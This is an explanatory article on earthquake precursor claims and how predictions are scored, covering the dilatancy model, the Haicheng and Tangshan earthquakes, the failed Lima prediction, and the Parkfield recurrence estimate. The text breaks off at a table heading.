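# Earthquake Precursor Claims and the Parkfield Prediction Experiment

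## What a precursor is and how a warning is scored

An earthquake precursor is a change that someone observes before an earthquake and claims as a signal of it. Common candidates include swarms of small earthquakes, radon in well water and odd animal behaviour. The earliest known report of such behaviour is from Greece in 373 BC, when rats, weasels, snakes and centipedes supposedly left their homes several days before a destructive earthquake. The US Geological Survey (USGS), the federal agency that monitors earthquakes, says that no scientists, including its own, have ever predicted a major earthquake. It objects that most supposed precursors frequently occur without an earthquake following. How much this weakens a particular signal depends on how often earthquakes happen, how often the signal appears, and how often the two occur together.

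### How a fault stores strain and releases it

The modern account of earthquakes grew out of the San Francisco earthquake of 1906. Surveyors repeated earlier triangulation measurements across the San Andreas fault. As USGS's *Earthquake Science in the U.S. Before 1906* recounts, they found that the ground had moved most at the fault and less farther away, so a line that had been straight was now curved. Henry Fielding Reid, a geologist at Johns Hopkins University, used these measurements to develop the theory of elastic rebound, which he published in 1910. The land on either side of a fault keeps moving while friction locks the fault, so the rock in between bends and stores elastic energy. When the fault slips, the rock springs back and releases part of that energy as seismic waves. USGS gives the example of a fence built straight across the fault. It slowly bends into an S, then breaks in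 the earthquake into two straight pieces that no longer meet. A real fence near Bolinas, north of San Francisco, ended up about 8.5 feet (2.6 metres) out of line.

Elastic rebound theory suggests two possible ways to predict earthquakes, but guarantees neither. If strain builds steadily, a fault section that has slipped before might slip again after a similar interval, which was the reasoning behind the Parkfield experiment in California. Rock close to failure might also change in some way that instruments can detect. However, the theory does not specify how much strain a given fault can bear, and it does not require any outward sign before the fault slips.

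Magnitude measures the size of an earthquake at its source. Each earthquake has one magnitude, while the intensity of shaking varies from place to place. The scale now in general use starts from the seismic moment, M₀, which is the rigidity of the rock multiplied by the area of fault that slipped and the distance it slipped. USGS's *Earthquake Magnitude, Energy Release, and Shaking Intensity* gives the conversion, with M₀ in newton-metres:

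M = ⅔ (log₁₀ M₀ − 9.1)

Each whole step in magnitude means ten times the amplitude on a seismogram and about 32 times the energy. In ordinary crustal rock, a magnitude 6 earthquake corresponds to roughly 40 centimetres of slip on a patch of fault 10 kilometres long and 10 kilometres wide. USGS estimates that if the whole San Andreas fault, about 1,400 kilometres, broke at once with ten metres of slip, the earthquake would be about magnitude 8.5.

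Small earthquakes outnumber large ones in a regular proportion. The Gutenberg-Richter law gives the number N of earthquakes of magnitude M or above in a region over some period:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

Here a reflects how active the region is, and b, the b-value, sets the proportion of small earthquakes to large. *Developing, Testing, and Communicating Earthquake Forecasts*, a review by Mizrahi, Dallo and colleagues (2024), reports that b is close to 1 in large regions. A region with one earthquake of magnitude 6 or more every 20 years should therefore have one of magnitude 5 or more every two years, and five of magnitude 4 or more every year. These rates are evidence against the popular idea that small earthquakes safely release the strain. Releasing the energy of one magnitude 6 earthquake would take about 32 of magnitude 5, but the region should have only ten every 20 years.

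Earthquakes also cluster in time. The Japanese seismologist Fusakichi Omori found in 1894 that aftershocks die away roughly in inverse proportion to the time elapsed. Seismologists now use a modified form of his law for the rate n at time t after an earthquake:

n(t) = K / (t + c)ᵖ

In *The Centenary of the Omori Formula for a Decay Law*, Utsu, Ogata and Matsu'ura (1995) concluded from a century of applications that K scales with the number of aftershocks, c matters only very early in the sequence, and p is usually between 0.9 and 1.5. When p is 1, the aftershock rate ten days after the earthquake is about a tenth of the rate after one day. The statistical ETAS model, in which every earthquake can trigger others, combines this decay with the Gutenberg-Richter law.

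### Prediction, forecast and early warning

An earthquake prediction gives the place, time and magnitude of a coming earthquake within stated limits, before the event. The wider the limits, the easier it is for a prediction to come true by chance. USGS's *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities* gives the example of predicting a magnitude 4 somewhere in the United States within 30 days, which some earthquake will always fit. Even in the single region described above, which has five earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more a year, a prediction of one in the coming month will be right by luck about a third of the time, if the earthquakes occur independently.

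A forecast is a probability that an earthquake of a given size will occur in a given area and period. USGS cites a 60% chance of a magnitude 6.7 earthquake in the Los Angeles region within 30 years, for example. USGS mostly uses "forecast" for the days and weeks after a large earthquake and "probabilities" for longer periods, but Mizrahi and colleagues use "forecast" for both. No single earthquake can prove such a figure right or wrong. Testing it requires a long run of forecasts, to see whether events given a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time.

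Early warning differs from prediction in that it requires no precursor. USGS's *Earthquake Early Warning Overview* describes ShakeAlert, which covers the American West Coast, as a system that detects an earthquake already under way, estimates its size and location, and alerts people before the strong shaking reaches them. USGS estimates that the alerts give seconds to tens of seconds of warning, which is enough to take cover or trigger an automatic shutdown.

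Much of the disagreement over whether earthquakes are predictable depends on which of these activities each side has in mind. *How to quantify earthquake predictability?* (Zhuang and Sornette, 2026) traces the debate through the late 1990s. Robert Geller and colleagues argued in 1997 that useful, reliable prediction of individual earthquakes was unlikely to be possible. Max Wyss replied that this did not make earthquakes completely unpredictable, and *Nature* ran a seven-week debate on the question in 1999. Thomas Jordan later separated a scientific prediction, meaning a testable hypothesis about future earthquakes, from a useful one, which is accurate and timely enough to act on. A signal can provide a scientific prediction that is still too inaccurate or too late to act on.

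### Hits, misses and the base rate

Under a rule for raising alarms, each week has one of four outcomes: a hit (an alarm and an earthquake), a false alarm (an alarm but no earthquake), a miss (an earthquake but no alarm), or a correct silence (neither).

Suppose a region has a magnitude 6 earthquake every 20 years on average. An instrument shows a certain signal in 80% of the weeks before such an earthquake and in only 5% of other weeks. Most people would call that an excellent precursor. Over a century, or 5,218 weeks, the expected counts are these:

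| | Earthquake follows within the week | No earthquake follows | All weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal present | 4 hits | 261 false alarms | 265 |
| Signal absent | 1 miss | 4,952 correct silences | 4,953 |
| All weeks | 5 | 5,213 | 5,218 |

An earthquake follows in four of the 265 weeks with the signal, a probability of about 1.5%. The base rate, the probability of an earthquake in any week, is 5/5,218, or about 0.1%. The signal therefore raises the probability almost 16-fold, which would be a valuable finding, but it still gives about 65 false alarms for every correct one. For half the alarms to be followed by an earthquake, the signal would have to appear in fewer than one in a thousand weeks without an earthquake, instead of the present one in twenty.

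The 80% hit rate contributes little to this result. A signal present in 80% of all weeks would have the same hit rate but carry no information. Yet retrospective claims often supply only the hit rate, because the person making the claim starts from known earthquakes and looks back through the records just before them. Someone who finds a radon spike before four earthquakes out of five has filled in only the left-hand column of the table. To judge whether the spike means anything, they also need the next column, which shows how often spikes occur when no earthquake follows. Filling it in requires going through thousands of weeks without earthquakes.

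### The error diagram

Seismologists plot both kinds of failure on one graph, the error diagram, which *Earthquake forecasting* (2013) traces to a 1990 paper by G. Molchan. The vertical axis shows n, the share of earthquakes missed, and the horizontal axis shows τ, the share of time under alarm. A rule that never raises an alarm sits at the top left, with every earthquake missed and no time under alarm. A permanent alarm sits at the bottom right. Random alarms fall, on average, along the straight line between these corners, because a random alarm that is on 30% of the time will catch about 30% of the earthquakes. Molchan's *Space-Time Earthquake Prediction* (2008) extends τ to cover area as well as time.

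A method with skill falls below the line. Molchan and Romashkova (2010), in *Earthquake prediction analysis*, measure skill as H = 1 − (n + τ), which is 0 for random alarms and 1 for perfect ones. Most signals vary in strength, so each alarm threshold gives a different point, and together the points trace a curve. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) describes a summary score equal to the area above that curve, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

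The imaginary signal misses 20% of earthquakes and keeps the region under alarm 5.1% of the time, so H is 0.75. That is a very good score, even though 65 out of 66 warnings are false. H is the share of earthquakes predicted minus the share of weeks under alarm, and the region has about a thousand weeks for each earthquake, so dozens of false alarms lower H only slightly. The diagram can show that a signal carries information, but whether anyone should act on it also depends on how expensive or disruptive the action would be.

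*Earthquake Prediction* (2008) treats prediction as a sequence of decisions that should minimise total losses, including both the damage from missed earthquakes and the cost of alarms. At odds of 1 in 66, a precaution is worthwhile only if it would save more than 66 times its cost when an earthquake comes. Checking emergency supplies probably meets that test, but evacuating a city would mean keeping it empty for five years of every century.

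Forecasts stated as probabilities need a different score because they don't declare alarms. The usual one, which Mizrahi and colleagues set out, is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. The difference between two forecasts' log-likelihoods, divided by the number of earthquakes, is the information gain per earthquake. A forecaster who announced 1.5% in weeks with the imaginary signal and 0.02% in weeks without it would gain about 1.9 (in natural logarithms) over one who announced the base rate every week. That is roughly equivalent to giving each week with an earthquake between six and seven times the base rate. This is less than the sixteenfold rise in signal weeks because one earthquake came in a week without the signal, when the forecast was only 0.02%.

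### What a claim must survive

These scores mean little unless the claimant defines the anomaly in advance. If 20 instruments vary independently, and each strays outside its normal range in 5% of weeks for reasons unconnected with earthquakes, at least one will look anomalous in 64% of weeks. A researcher who can choose the instrument after an earthquake will therefore usually find an anomaly in the week before it.

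The time window must also be fixed in advance, for the same reason. An instrument that gives abnormal readings in 5% of weeks has a 49% chance of doing so at least once in the 13 weeks before an earthquake. Area and magnitude leave similar room for adjustment. Mizrahi and colleagues also ask for an independent earthquake catalogue to be named beforehand. Different networks can assign different magnitudes to the same earthquake, so a prediction of "magnitude 6 or more" may succeed in one catalogue and fail in another. They attribute much of the irreproducibility of past claims to a lack of this kind of testability.

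Once the rules are fixed, someone must count every alarm, including those that no earthquake followed, and compare the result with what a method without the signal would have achieved. The choice of that null model can determine whether the method appears to have skill. Suppose an alarm covers a tenth of a region's surface, where half of the region's earthquakes have always occurred. If τ measures the share of area covered, it is 0.1, and n, the share of earthquakes missed, is 0.5, so the method appears to have considerable skill. If τ instead measures the share of earthquakes one would expect inside the alarm zone, it rises to 0.5 and the skill disappears, because the alarm only marks where earthquakes were already known to be common.

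Clustering in time creates the same illusion. If shaking from a moderate earthquake released radon into a well, radon would be high just when Omori's law makes further earthquakes likely. Alarms based on it would easily beat a null model in which earthquakes occur at random at a constant rate (a Poisson process). Zhuang and Sornette show mathematically that any departure from a constant rate, as in ETAS, yields a positive information gain over such a model. Beating a Poisson model is therefore no evidence for a new precursor. The radon would have to improve on a forecast that already uses the earthquake catalogue, and in this example it would add nothing.

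The last requirement is a prospective test, in which the rules and forecasts are fixed before the data arrive. Researchers who test a method on past earthquakes already know where and when they happened, and that knowledge can influence their choice of data, threshold or region, even if they are careful and honest. Mizrahi and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a method will do no better in a prospective test than it did on past data. To prevent this bias, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international testing project, ran forecasting models in automated centres, where developers could not adjust them, and tested them on data that were new to both the models and their developers.

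Such tests are slow because they need several earthquakes. If random alarms covered 5% of the time, they would catch a single earthquake 1 time in 20, but they would catch at least four out of five only about once in 30,000 attempts. A region with a magnitude 6 earthquake every 20 years takes a century to produce five, so most published evaluations use past data instead of waiting. Researchers can shorten the wait by pooling many regions or counting smaller earthquakes, but they must then assume that the signal behaves the same way across those regions or magnitudes.

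## The 1970s: rock dilatancy, Haicheng and Tangshan

In the early 1970s many seismologists thought they could avoid the long wait for statistics on possible precursors, because laboratory experiments seemed to have revealed one with a known cause. Rock squeezed in a press swells before it breaks, and the swelling changes properties that instruments can measure from a distance. If the crust behaves the same way, similar changes should appear before earthquakes.

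The mood of the time encouraged this hope. Plate tectonics had won wide acceptance only in the 1960s, and in Science Friday's *The Rise And Fall Of Earthquake Prediction* the USGS seismologist Susan Hough describes an atmosphere in which old paradigms were falling. In October 1973 The Spectator reported that the journal *Nature* had called for urgent thought about the social effects of prediction and had suggested a United Nations agency for earthquake defence. In 1976 the US National Research Council concluded that, with enough effort, prediction "may be possible within 10 years" in well-instrumented areas. Brian Fisher Johnson quotes that report in his magazine article *Earthquake Prediction* and adds that Congress set up a national earthquake programme in 1977 and intended up to half of its $30 million budget for prediction research. Geller, Jackson and colleagues argue in *Earthquakes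 Cannot Be Predicted* that the 1970s were a brief exception, and that leading seismologists in other eras generally thought prediction was not feasible.

### The dilatancy-diffusion model

Dilatancy is the increase in a rock's volume as stress opens small cracks in it. *The dilatancy-diffusion hypothesis and earthquake predictability* (Main, Bell and colleagues, 2012) reports that dilatancy in crystalline rock typically begins at about half the stress that will break the sample, or somewhat above. Amos Nur proposed in 1972 that dilatancy could explain signals reported before earthquakes. Christopher Scholz, Lynn Sykes and Yash Aggarwal, of the Lamont-Doherty observatory in New York State, set out the full sequence in *Science* in 1973.

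The sequence starts with a locked fault and rock that bends elastically around it. Once the stress is high enough, cracks open faster than groundwater can seep into them, and the water pressure in the rock drops. That pressure normally offsets part of the load that clamps the two sides of the fault together, so when it drops, the rock becomes stronger for a time, which delays the earthquake. Cracking then slows, water flows in from the surrounding rock, and the pressure recovers. The rock loses its extra strength and the fault slips.

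Seismologists hoped to follow this process through the speeds of two kinds of seismic wave. P waves squeeze the rock as they pass, while the slower S waves shear it. The ratio of their speeds depends on K, the rock's resistance to compression, and μ, its resistance to shear:

(V_P / V_S)² = K/μ + 4/3

In ordinary rock K/μ is about 5/3, which makes the ratio of P-wave to S-wave speed about 1.73. Cracks that are only partly filled with water make rock much easier to compress but have less effect on its resistance to shear. If they lowered K by 30% and left μ unchanged, the speed ratio would fall to 1.58, a drop of about 9%. Water resists compression, so K and the speed ratio would rise again as the cracks filled. The warning sign was therefore a fall in the speed ratio followed by a recovery, with the earthquake due soon afterward.

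The model also appeared to explain other reported precursors. Swelling rock would tilt the ground, water entering cracks would change the rock's electrical resistance, and fresh cracks would release radon. The model also offered a way to estimate magnitude from how long the precursors lasted. Water needs roughly L²/D to diffuse into a zone of width L, where D measures how easily water moves through the rock. If a zone one kilometre wide took a day to refill, a zone 30 kilometres wide would take 900 days. Scholz and his colleagues found that the precursors then in the literature had lasted longer before larger earthquakes. Forecasters would therefore be able to use the dip's position to predict where an earthquake would occur, its duration to predict the magnitude, and its end to predict the time.

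They concluded that precursors occur before "many, and perhaps all earthquakes" and that prediction could be deterministic, with no need for probabilities. Main and colleagues call these statements wildly over-optimistic in hindsight. *Two models for earthquake forerunners*, published in 1975, already gave reason for caution. It compared the American model with a Soviet one that explained the same signals by the growth of cracks, without any flow of water. A dip and recovery would have fitted either model, so observing that pattern could not have confirmed the diffusion on which the estimates of time and magnitude relied.

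### The search for the velocity change

The first reports came from Garm, in Soviet Tajikistan, where A. N. Semyenov wrote in 1969 that the ratio of wave speeds had fallen before earthquakes and then returned to normal. Aggarwal, Sykes and two colleagues looked for the same pattern in small earthquakes near Blue Mountain Lake in New York State, and reported in 1973 that they had found it. An informal prediction of a small earthquake at the lake that year came true. Also in 1973, Caltech seismologists found that most of the change was in the P-wave speed, as the model required.

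These measurements were prone to error. Over the same path, the ratio of P-wave to S-wave speed equals the S wave's travel time divided by the P wave's. From a source 20 kilometres away, the P wave takes about 3.3 seconds and the S wave about 5.8. The S wave arrives while the ground is still shaking from the P wave, and misreading its arrival by 0.2 seconds changes the ratio by 3 or 4%. The early studies also used natural earthquakes, whose positions and starting times seismologists had to estimate from the same records. Because these earthquakes occurred in different places, their waves travelled along different paths, and a difference between paths could be mistaken for a change in the rock.

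Quarry blasts avoid most of these problems because the source stays in a known place and the waves follow the same path each time. Seismologists who timed such blasts found no comparable variation in wave speeds. A separate analysis of two Californian earthquakes concluded that the reported changes more likely had other causes, including data being selected after the event. In 1976 a velocity anomaly led to a prediction of a magnitude 5.5 to 6.5 earthquake near Los Angeles, but no such earthquake occurred. Reports of large velocity changes had mostly stopped by 1980.

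Main and colleagues show how easily selection can produce such a signal. They reprint a graph that Scholz and his colleagues had used as evidence, in which the number of small earthquakes falls and recovers before a magnitude 3 earthquake. Beside it they plot random events at a similar average rate, 50 a day, sampled every 12 hours, and these show similar dips. Counting statistics would suggest this, because if each point is a 12-hour count averaging 25, ordinary scatter is about five either way, or 20%.

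The laboratory evidence was sound but incomplete. Main and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment in which Sammonds and others compressed one dry sample and one full of water, with its boundaries sealed. In the wet sample, the water pressure dropped as cracks opened and failure came later, as the model requires. But the seal kept water from flowing in, so the pressure never recovered. As of 2012, Main and colleagues knew of no experiment that had demonstrated the final phase, the recovery of pressure by diffusion, which was supposed to trigger the earthquake.

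The crust also differs from a laboratory sample in ways that could suppress dilatancy. Most moderate and large earthquakes occur on faults that have already broken many times, whereas experimenters generally use intact, uniform rock. They also deform it far faster than plates do, and dilatancy shrinks as the rate of deformation falls. A laboratory sample has a definite edge, but nobody has identified a corresponding "preparation zone" around a real fault, so there is no length L from which to calculate the size of the coming earthquake.

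### Haicheng, 4 February 1975

While Americans were testing a physical theory, China was recording possible precursors of every kind. The programme began after the Xingtai earthquakes of 1966. At its peak it included 35,000 amateur groups in schools, factories and public buildings, according to *Revisiting the predictability of the Haicheng and Tangshan earthquakes* (Sornette, Mearns and Wheatley, 2020). Volunteers watched wells, animals and simple electrical meters, while professionals surveyed the ground and ran the seismographs.

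Two accounts of what happened at Haicheng, in the north-eastern province of Liaoning, matter most. R. D. Adams, a New Zealand seismologist, visited in September 1975 and believed he was the first foreign seismologist to see the area after the earthquake. In *The Haicheng, China, Earthquake of 4 February, 1975*, he relied on what his Chinese hosts told him and called the earthquake the first major one to be successfully predicted. In 2006 Kelin Wang, of the Geological Survey of Canada, and colleagues published a reconstruction based on formerly classified documents and interviews with people who had taken part.

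By about 1970, the State Seismological Bureau had identified Liaoning as a danger area, mainly because large earthquakes in northern China seemed to be migrating towards it. Surveys then showed the land tilting to the north-west and the area around Yingkou, near Haicheng, sinking by 3 to 5 millimetres a year. In June 1974 the bureau expected an earthquake of about magnitude 6 in southern Liaoning that year or the next. The provincial seismologists added stations and gave more weight to amateur reports, which soon included changes in well water, odd electric currents and strange animal behaviour. According to Science Friday, investigators later traced some of these anomalies to irrigation.

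The first alarm was false. On 22 December 1974 an earthquake of about magnitude 5 shook the province (Adams gives 4.8, Science Friday 5.2). The provincial earthquake office predicted another of magnitude 5 by 5 January, but none came. Six hundred workers stayed away from an oilfield. Adams also heard that people in the Yingkou area had left their houses for two days around that time. Through January officials still did not know where the earthquake would strike, and they issued warnings as far away as Dandong, 170 kilometres to the east.

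On 1 February the Yingkou station recorded a magnitude 0.4 earthquake about 20 kilometres away, apparently the first it had ever recorded so close. More followed from the same distance on 3 February, and activity rose sharply that evening. The largest foreshock came at 7:51 the next morning. Adams gives its magnitude as 4.7, and Science Friday gives 5.1. Adams reports a general warning at 2 p.m. for Yingkou and Haicheng counties to expect an earthquake within two days. The magnitude 7.3 mainshock struck at 7:36 that evening.

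Wang's team found a less orderly process. Highly Allochthonous' *A genuine quake prediction, or inspired guesswork?* (2006), a blog post quoting a *Geotimes* report on the study, lists the main findings. Officials had issued two "middle-term" predictions, the first in June 1974 for the next one to two years, but no official short-term prediction, which would have covered the next few months. Some officials made "imminent" predictions in the last 24 hours before the earthquake because of the foreshocks. These predictions had the right place but gave no time and too low a magnitude. The Chinese magazine Beijing Review (2006) still maintained that the authorities had made both medium- and short-term predictions in January 1975.

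The accounts also disagree about the evacuation. According to a USGS page, *Historic Earthquakes*, Chinese officials ordered the evacuation of Haicheng the day before the earthquake. Adams dates the order to the afternoon of the earthquake and found that it did not cover Anshan, a steel city of about a million people 50 kilometres to the north. Science Friday, drawing on Wang's study, reports that local officials made separate decisions after the morning foreshock, with no common plan. In Yingkou County, the head of the earthquake office, a former army officer named Cao Xianqing, had been preparing since late January and had organised rescue and transport teams, winter clothing and more than 55,000 pounds (25 tonnes) of baked food. Elsewhere, many people went outside without an order because the foreshocks had frightened them. In one village, a film operator showed films outdoors to draw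 people out of their houses.

The reported death toll rose as more information came out. Geller and colleagues quote a 1976 report in *Science* that "very few people were killed", and *This Day in History*, in the magazine *That's*, gives an early figure of fewer than 300. An official Chinese publication of 1988 gave 1,328 deaths. Wang's team gave 2,041, and a breakdown in IKCEST's *The situation of earthquake in Liaoning Province in 1975* (2018) explains the difference: the earthquake killed 1,328 people directly, cold killed 372 and fires killed 341. Cold and fire caused about a third of the deaths. The breakdown does not separate people who had left home because of a warning from those whom the earthquake made homeless.

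Even 2,041 deaths is a small number for an earthquake that destroyed much of Haicheng, in a region of about a million people. USGS once suggested that 100,000 casualties might ordinarily have been expected, and *Historic Earthquakes* gives an estimate of more than 150,000. *Historic Earthquakes* counts injuries together with deaths, though both figures are sometimes mistaken for lives saved. Neither figure separates the effect of the warning from other factors. Many houses had wooden frames that withstood the shaking fairly well, and the schools, offices and shops of unreinforced brick and concrete were mostly empty when the earthquake struck at 7:36 p.m. Wang's team concluded that the evacuations, the wooden-framed houses and the time of day together saved thousands of lives.

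### Tangshan, 28 July 1976

*Mass Campaigns and Earthquakes* (1979) records that American seismologists visited China from 12 to 30 June 1976 to study the success at Haicheng. Four weeks after they left, at 3:42 a.m., a magnitude 7.8 earthquake destroyed Tangshan, an industrial city about 450 kilometres from Haicheng. The fault ran directly beneath the city, and most people were asleep indoors. The official death toll was about 242,000, though Taipei Times (2006) cites other estimates of up to 650,000.

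Officials had issued no warning before the Tangshan earthquake. It had no foreshocks like those that had finally prompted officials to act at Haicheng. The wider network reported anomalies, but they did not indicate that an earthquake would strike Tangshan. Sornette and colleagues mapped them from a list that the Chinese scientist Jian-zhong Zheng published in 1981. Changes in underground stress clustered more around Beijing than around Tangshan. Some of the last radon anomalies were over 400 kilometres from the epicentre, and the gravity and magnetic anomalies tended to appear farther away as the earthquake approached. This scatter confused seismologists at the time.

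Some Chinese writers nevertheless blame the officials for the failure. Taipei Times reports a claim by Zhang, who wrote a book on the Tangshan warnings, that a seismologist named Huang submitted a written prediction on 14 July of an earthquake of magnitude 5 or above between 15 July and 5 August. The Tangshan earthquake fell within those dates, but at magnitude 7.8 it released about 16,000 times the energy of a magnitude 5, and a warning of the smaller event would hardly have justified evacuating a city. Judging Huang's success would also require knowing how many similar warnings other observers had submitted that year. *The success of the prediction of Haicheng earthquake* (Peng, 2008) is similarly critical, contrasting success at Haicheng with "negligence" at Tangshan.

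Sornette and colleagues argue that the information was available but nobody had combined it. They counted the anomalies, ignoring their type and position. The count rose from 15 to 25 to 102 over the last three years before Tangshan. Before Haicheng it rose from 3 to 10 to 38, and the last increase would be very unlikely if the underlying rate had stayed the same (p = 0.00003). They fitted the Tangshan series with a curve that accelerates towards a critical date, and concluded from a mock real-time exercise that this method might have given a few days' warning.

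The counts are weak evidence, because the list contains only anomalies that someone had already linked to these two earthquakes. For electric currents in the ground, Zheng listed 13 stations, whereas the official post-mortem mapped 41, of which 15 had recorded no anomaly. Liaoning's seismologists also expanded their monitoring after June 1974, in the final year before Haicheng, and more people looking for anomalies will report more of them. An unusually dry period preceded Tangshan, which would lower the water in wells and raise its radon. Sornette and colleagues concede that their sample is too small to establish normal behaviour and that they need data from other earthquakes.

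### Whether Haicheng could be repeated

Haicheng was a success in that people acted before a large earthquake and many survived because they did. Hough calls it the first, and so far only, case in which someone predicted a large earthquake. The long preparation deserves part of the credit, even if the anomalies that prompted it were unrelated to the earthquake. Because of it, Yingkou had a seismograph close to the foreshocks, an official with food and rescue teams ready, and residents who had learned what to fear.

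The precursors are much harder to credit. According to Wang's team, "the foreshocks alone" triggered the final decisions to warn and evacuate. The ground tilt and other anomalies had drawn attention to southern Liaoning, but they had also contributed to the false alarm in December and to warnings across an area hundreds of kilometres wide. The June 1974 forecast looks better because it named roughly the right area and period, but Chinese experts met every year and commonly ended their meetings with predictions, so its value depends on how many of the other predictions failed.

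Politics makes the early record even less reliable. Geller and colleagues quote the American delegation's observation that belief in prediction had become "an element of ideological orthodoxy" during the Cultural Revolution. They think political pressure may have distorted the claims, and that foreshocks residents could feel may have caused much of the evacuation without any prediction. Wang's later work partly supports this suspicion, but also confirms that some officials issued warnings that saved lives.

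The method used at Haicheng was, in effect, to evacuate when small earthquakes became frequent enough to alarm people. Most bursts of small earthquakes die away without a large one, and many large earthquakes have no obvious foreshocks. Over these few years in China, the method gives a false alarm in December, a hit in February 1975 and a miss at Tangshan. *Seismological Studies of the 1975 Haicheng Earthquake* (1982) looked for a seismological criterion that would work elsewhere and concluded that its findings were "still very far" from one.

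The closest thing to a repeat came in 1997 at Jiashi, in Xinjiang, western China, during a sequence with 15 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more. *Predictions of the 1997 strong earthquakes in Jiashi, Xinjiang* reports eight short-term predictions, five of them correct. Local authorities acted on four, and nobody died in those earthquakes. The first two shocks, of magnitudes 6.4 and 6.3, came without warning, and one of the failed predictions was a public false alarm. Because earthquakes cluster, the five correct predictions could have helped local people without showing that the reported precursors added any information to the earthquake catalogue.

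### A dated prediction for Peru

The American programme soon faced alarms of its own. John Filson, then head of the USGS Office of Earthquake Studies, remembers researchers phoning him at dinner to report a large signal and insist that he do something. When no earthquake had occurred two or three days later, he would call back and learn that a burnt-out capacitor had caused the signal.

In 1980 Brian Brady, a scientist at the US Bureau of Mines who had studied how rock fails in mines, announced that a major earthquake would strike Lima, Peru, around 28 June 1981. William Spence of the USGS supported his work, and the claim became known as the Brady-Spence prediction. The National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, which advised the US government on such claims, found that the prediction rested on questionable theoretical assumptions. Its members said they would not be afraid to be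 in Lima during the four days around the predicted date.

No earthquake came. Unlike most precursor claims, Brady's prediction specified a city and a date, so it could be clearly proved wrong. The council's confidence was justified even before anyone examined the theory, because such an earthquake was so unlikely in any given four days. If a great earthquake struck Lima once a century on average, the chance would be about 1 in 9,000, so Brady needed strong evidence to show that one was likely on the date he gave.

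Johnson recounts that Filson travelled to Lima and tried to calm people through television and newspaper interviews. When the US ambassador and his wife served tuna sandwiches for dinner at the embassy, Filson first thought they were saving money. The ambassador's wife explained that the local staff, including the cooks, had gone to their home towns to die with their families.

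## How the Parkfield date was calculated and why it was missed

Parkfield is a small ranching community in central California, almost on the San Andreas fault and about halfway between San Francisco and Los Angeles. Moderate earthquakes struck there in 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, and probably in 1857, an average of 22 years apart. Brady had based his date for Lima on a theory of how rock fails. At Parkfield, seismologists could estimate when the next earthquake was due from the record of past ones on the same stretch of fault, without needing a precursor. The date would then help USGS decide where to concentrate instruments that might detect a precursor. In 1985 William Bakun and Allan Lindh, both of USGS, concluded that the next earthquake should come before 1993. It came on 28 September 2004 (*Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*, 2005).

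### Between a creeping fault and a locked one

Northwest of Parkfield, the two sides of the San Andreas fault creep past each other, while to the southeast, beyond Cholame, the fault is locked. Small shocks are common in the creeping section, but Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, knew of none there as large as magnitude 6. The locked section has very few small earthquakes and last broke in the Fort Tejon earthquake of 1857, of about magnitude 8. Parkfield lies between these sections. Beneath it, a patch of fault about 25 kilometres long, between 3 and 8 kilometres down, sticks while the fault below and to the northwest keeps moving at about 3.5 centimetres a year. Bakun and Lindh thought this steady motion might explain why the Parkfield earthquakes were so regular.

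They also thought the shape of the fault controlled where each rupture began and ended. The surface trace bends by 5 degrees at the northwestern end of the patch, under Middle Mountain, and steps sideways by a kilometre at the other end, near Gold Hill. *The Earthquake Prediction Experiment at Parkfield, California* (Roeloffs and Langbein, 1994) reports that more precise locations of small earthquakes later showed no sign of either feature at the depths where earthquakes start. The patch was still distinctive, because creep and small earthquakes both tapered off along its length. But without a bend and a step to confine the rupture, there was less reason to expect the same rupture every time.

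### Six dates and two matching foreshocks

The last two earthquakes in the series provide the strongest evidence for repetition. The 1934 and 1966 mainshocks had the same epicentre and magnitude, and both ruptured from northwest to southeast. A magnitude 5.1 foreshock came 17 minutes before each, and USGS describes the two foreshocks as nearly identical. Bakun and Thomas McEvilly, of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out these similarities in 1979. They suggested that Parkfield had a characteristic earthquake, one that repeats on the same fault section with similar size, place and rupture.

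The 1934 earthquake followed almost three days of foreshocks, including one of magnitude 5.0 about 55 hours before the mainshock, but nothing comparable happened in 1966. Nobody reported feeling foreshocks in 1881, 1901 or 1922, and none appear on the Berkeley seismograms from 1922, where a magnitude 4.5 shock would probably have been noticeable. The evidence for a foreshock 17 minutes before the mainshock therefore comes from two of the five earthquakes.

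There is less evidence for the older earthquakes. Seismograms from 1922 place the epicentre only within an 18-kilometre stretch of fault. For 1881 and 1901 there are only reports of shaking and damage. The first entry, 1857, refers to two foreshocks of about magnitude 6 that preceded the Fort Tejon earthquake. Bakun and Lindh placed them "probably" near Parkfield, but in a 1984 draft they had conceded that one or both might have occurred farther southeast.

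Two observations from 1966 also raised hopes that the fault had begun to slip before the earthquake. Visiting Japanese seismologists noticed fresh cracks along the fault trace twelve days before the earthquake, and an irrigation pipe that crossed the trace broke nine hours before. But nobody knows how much of the movement that broke the pipe happened in those last days, and according to the draft, the local clay tends to crack every spring as it dries.

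### A model with no late earthquakes

The five intervals between these earthquakes were about 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years. At the time, many seismologists favoured a time-predictable model, in which the wait after an earthquake is proportional to how far the fault slipped in it. The model did not work at Parkfield, where the 1922 and 1934 earthquakes seem to have had similar slip but were followed by waits of 12 and 32 years.

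Bakun and Lindh changed two assumptions. In their model, stress on the patch rises at a constant rate towards a fixed limit, and every earthquake relieves the same amount of stress, equivalent to 60 centimetres of slip. At their assumed loading rate of 2.8 centimetres a year, that stress takes about 21 years to rebuild. The whole patch must fail when the stress reaches the limit, but a local disturbance can occasionally set off the earthquake sooner, so the model allows early earthquakes but not late ones.

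Bakun and Lindh treated the 1934 earthquake as early, perhaps triggered by its own foreshocks. In their model, it relieved the usual amount of stress from a lower starting point, which left the fault with less stress than usual and made the next cycle longer. The 12 years before it and the 32 years after it add up to 44, or two cycles of 22, so the series was back on schedule by 1966. This explains both odd intervals, but Bakun and Lindh devised the explanation after seeing them and had no second early earthquake to test it on.

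### The line through five dates

To get a date, they numbered the earthquakes from 1 to 6 and fitted a straight line to their dates, leaving out number 5, the 1934 earthquake. With I as the earthquake's number, the line is:

date = 1836.2 + 21.7 × I

For the seventh earthquake it gives 1988.0. The table compares it with a line fitted to all six dates.

| Earthquake | Number | Actual date | Line without 1934 | Line with 1934 |
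|---|---|---|---|---|
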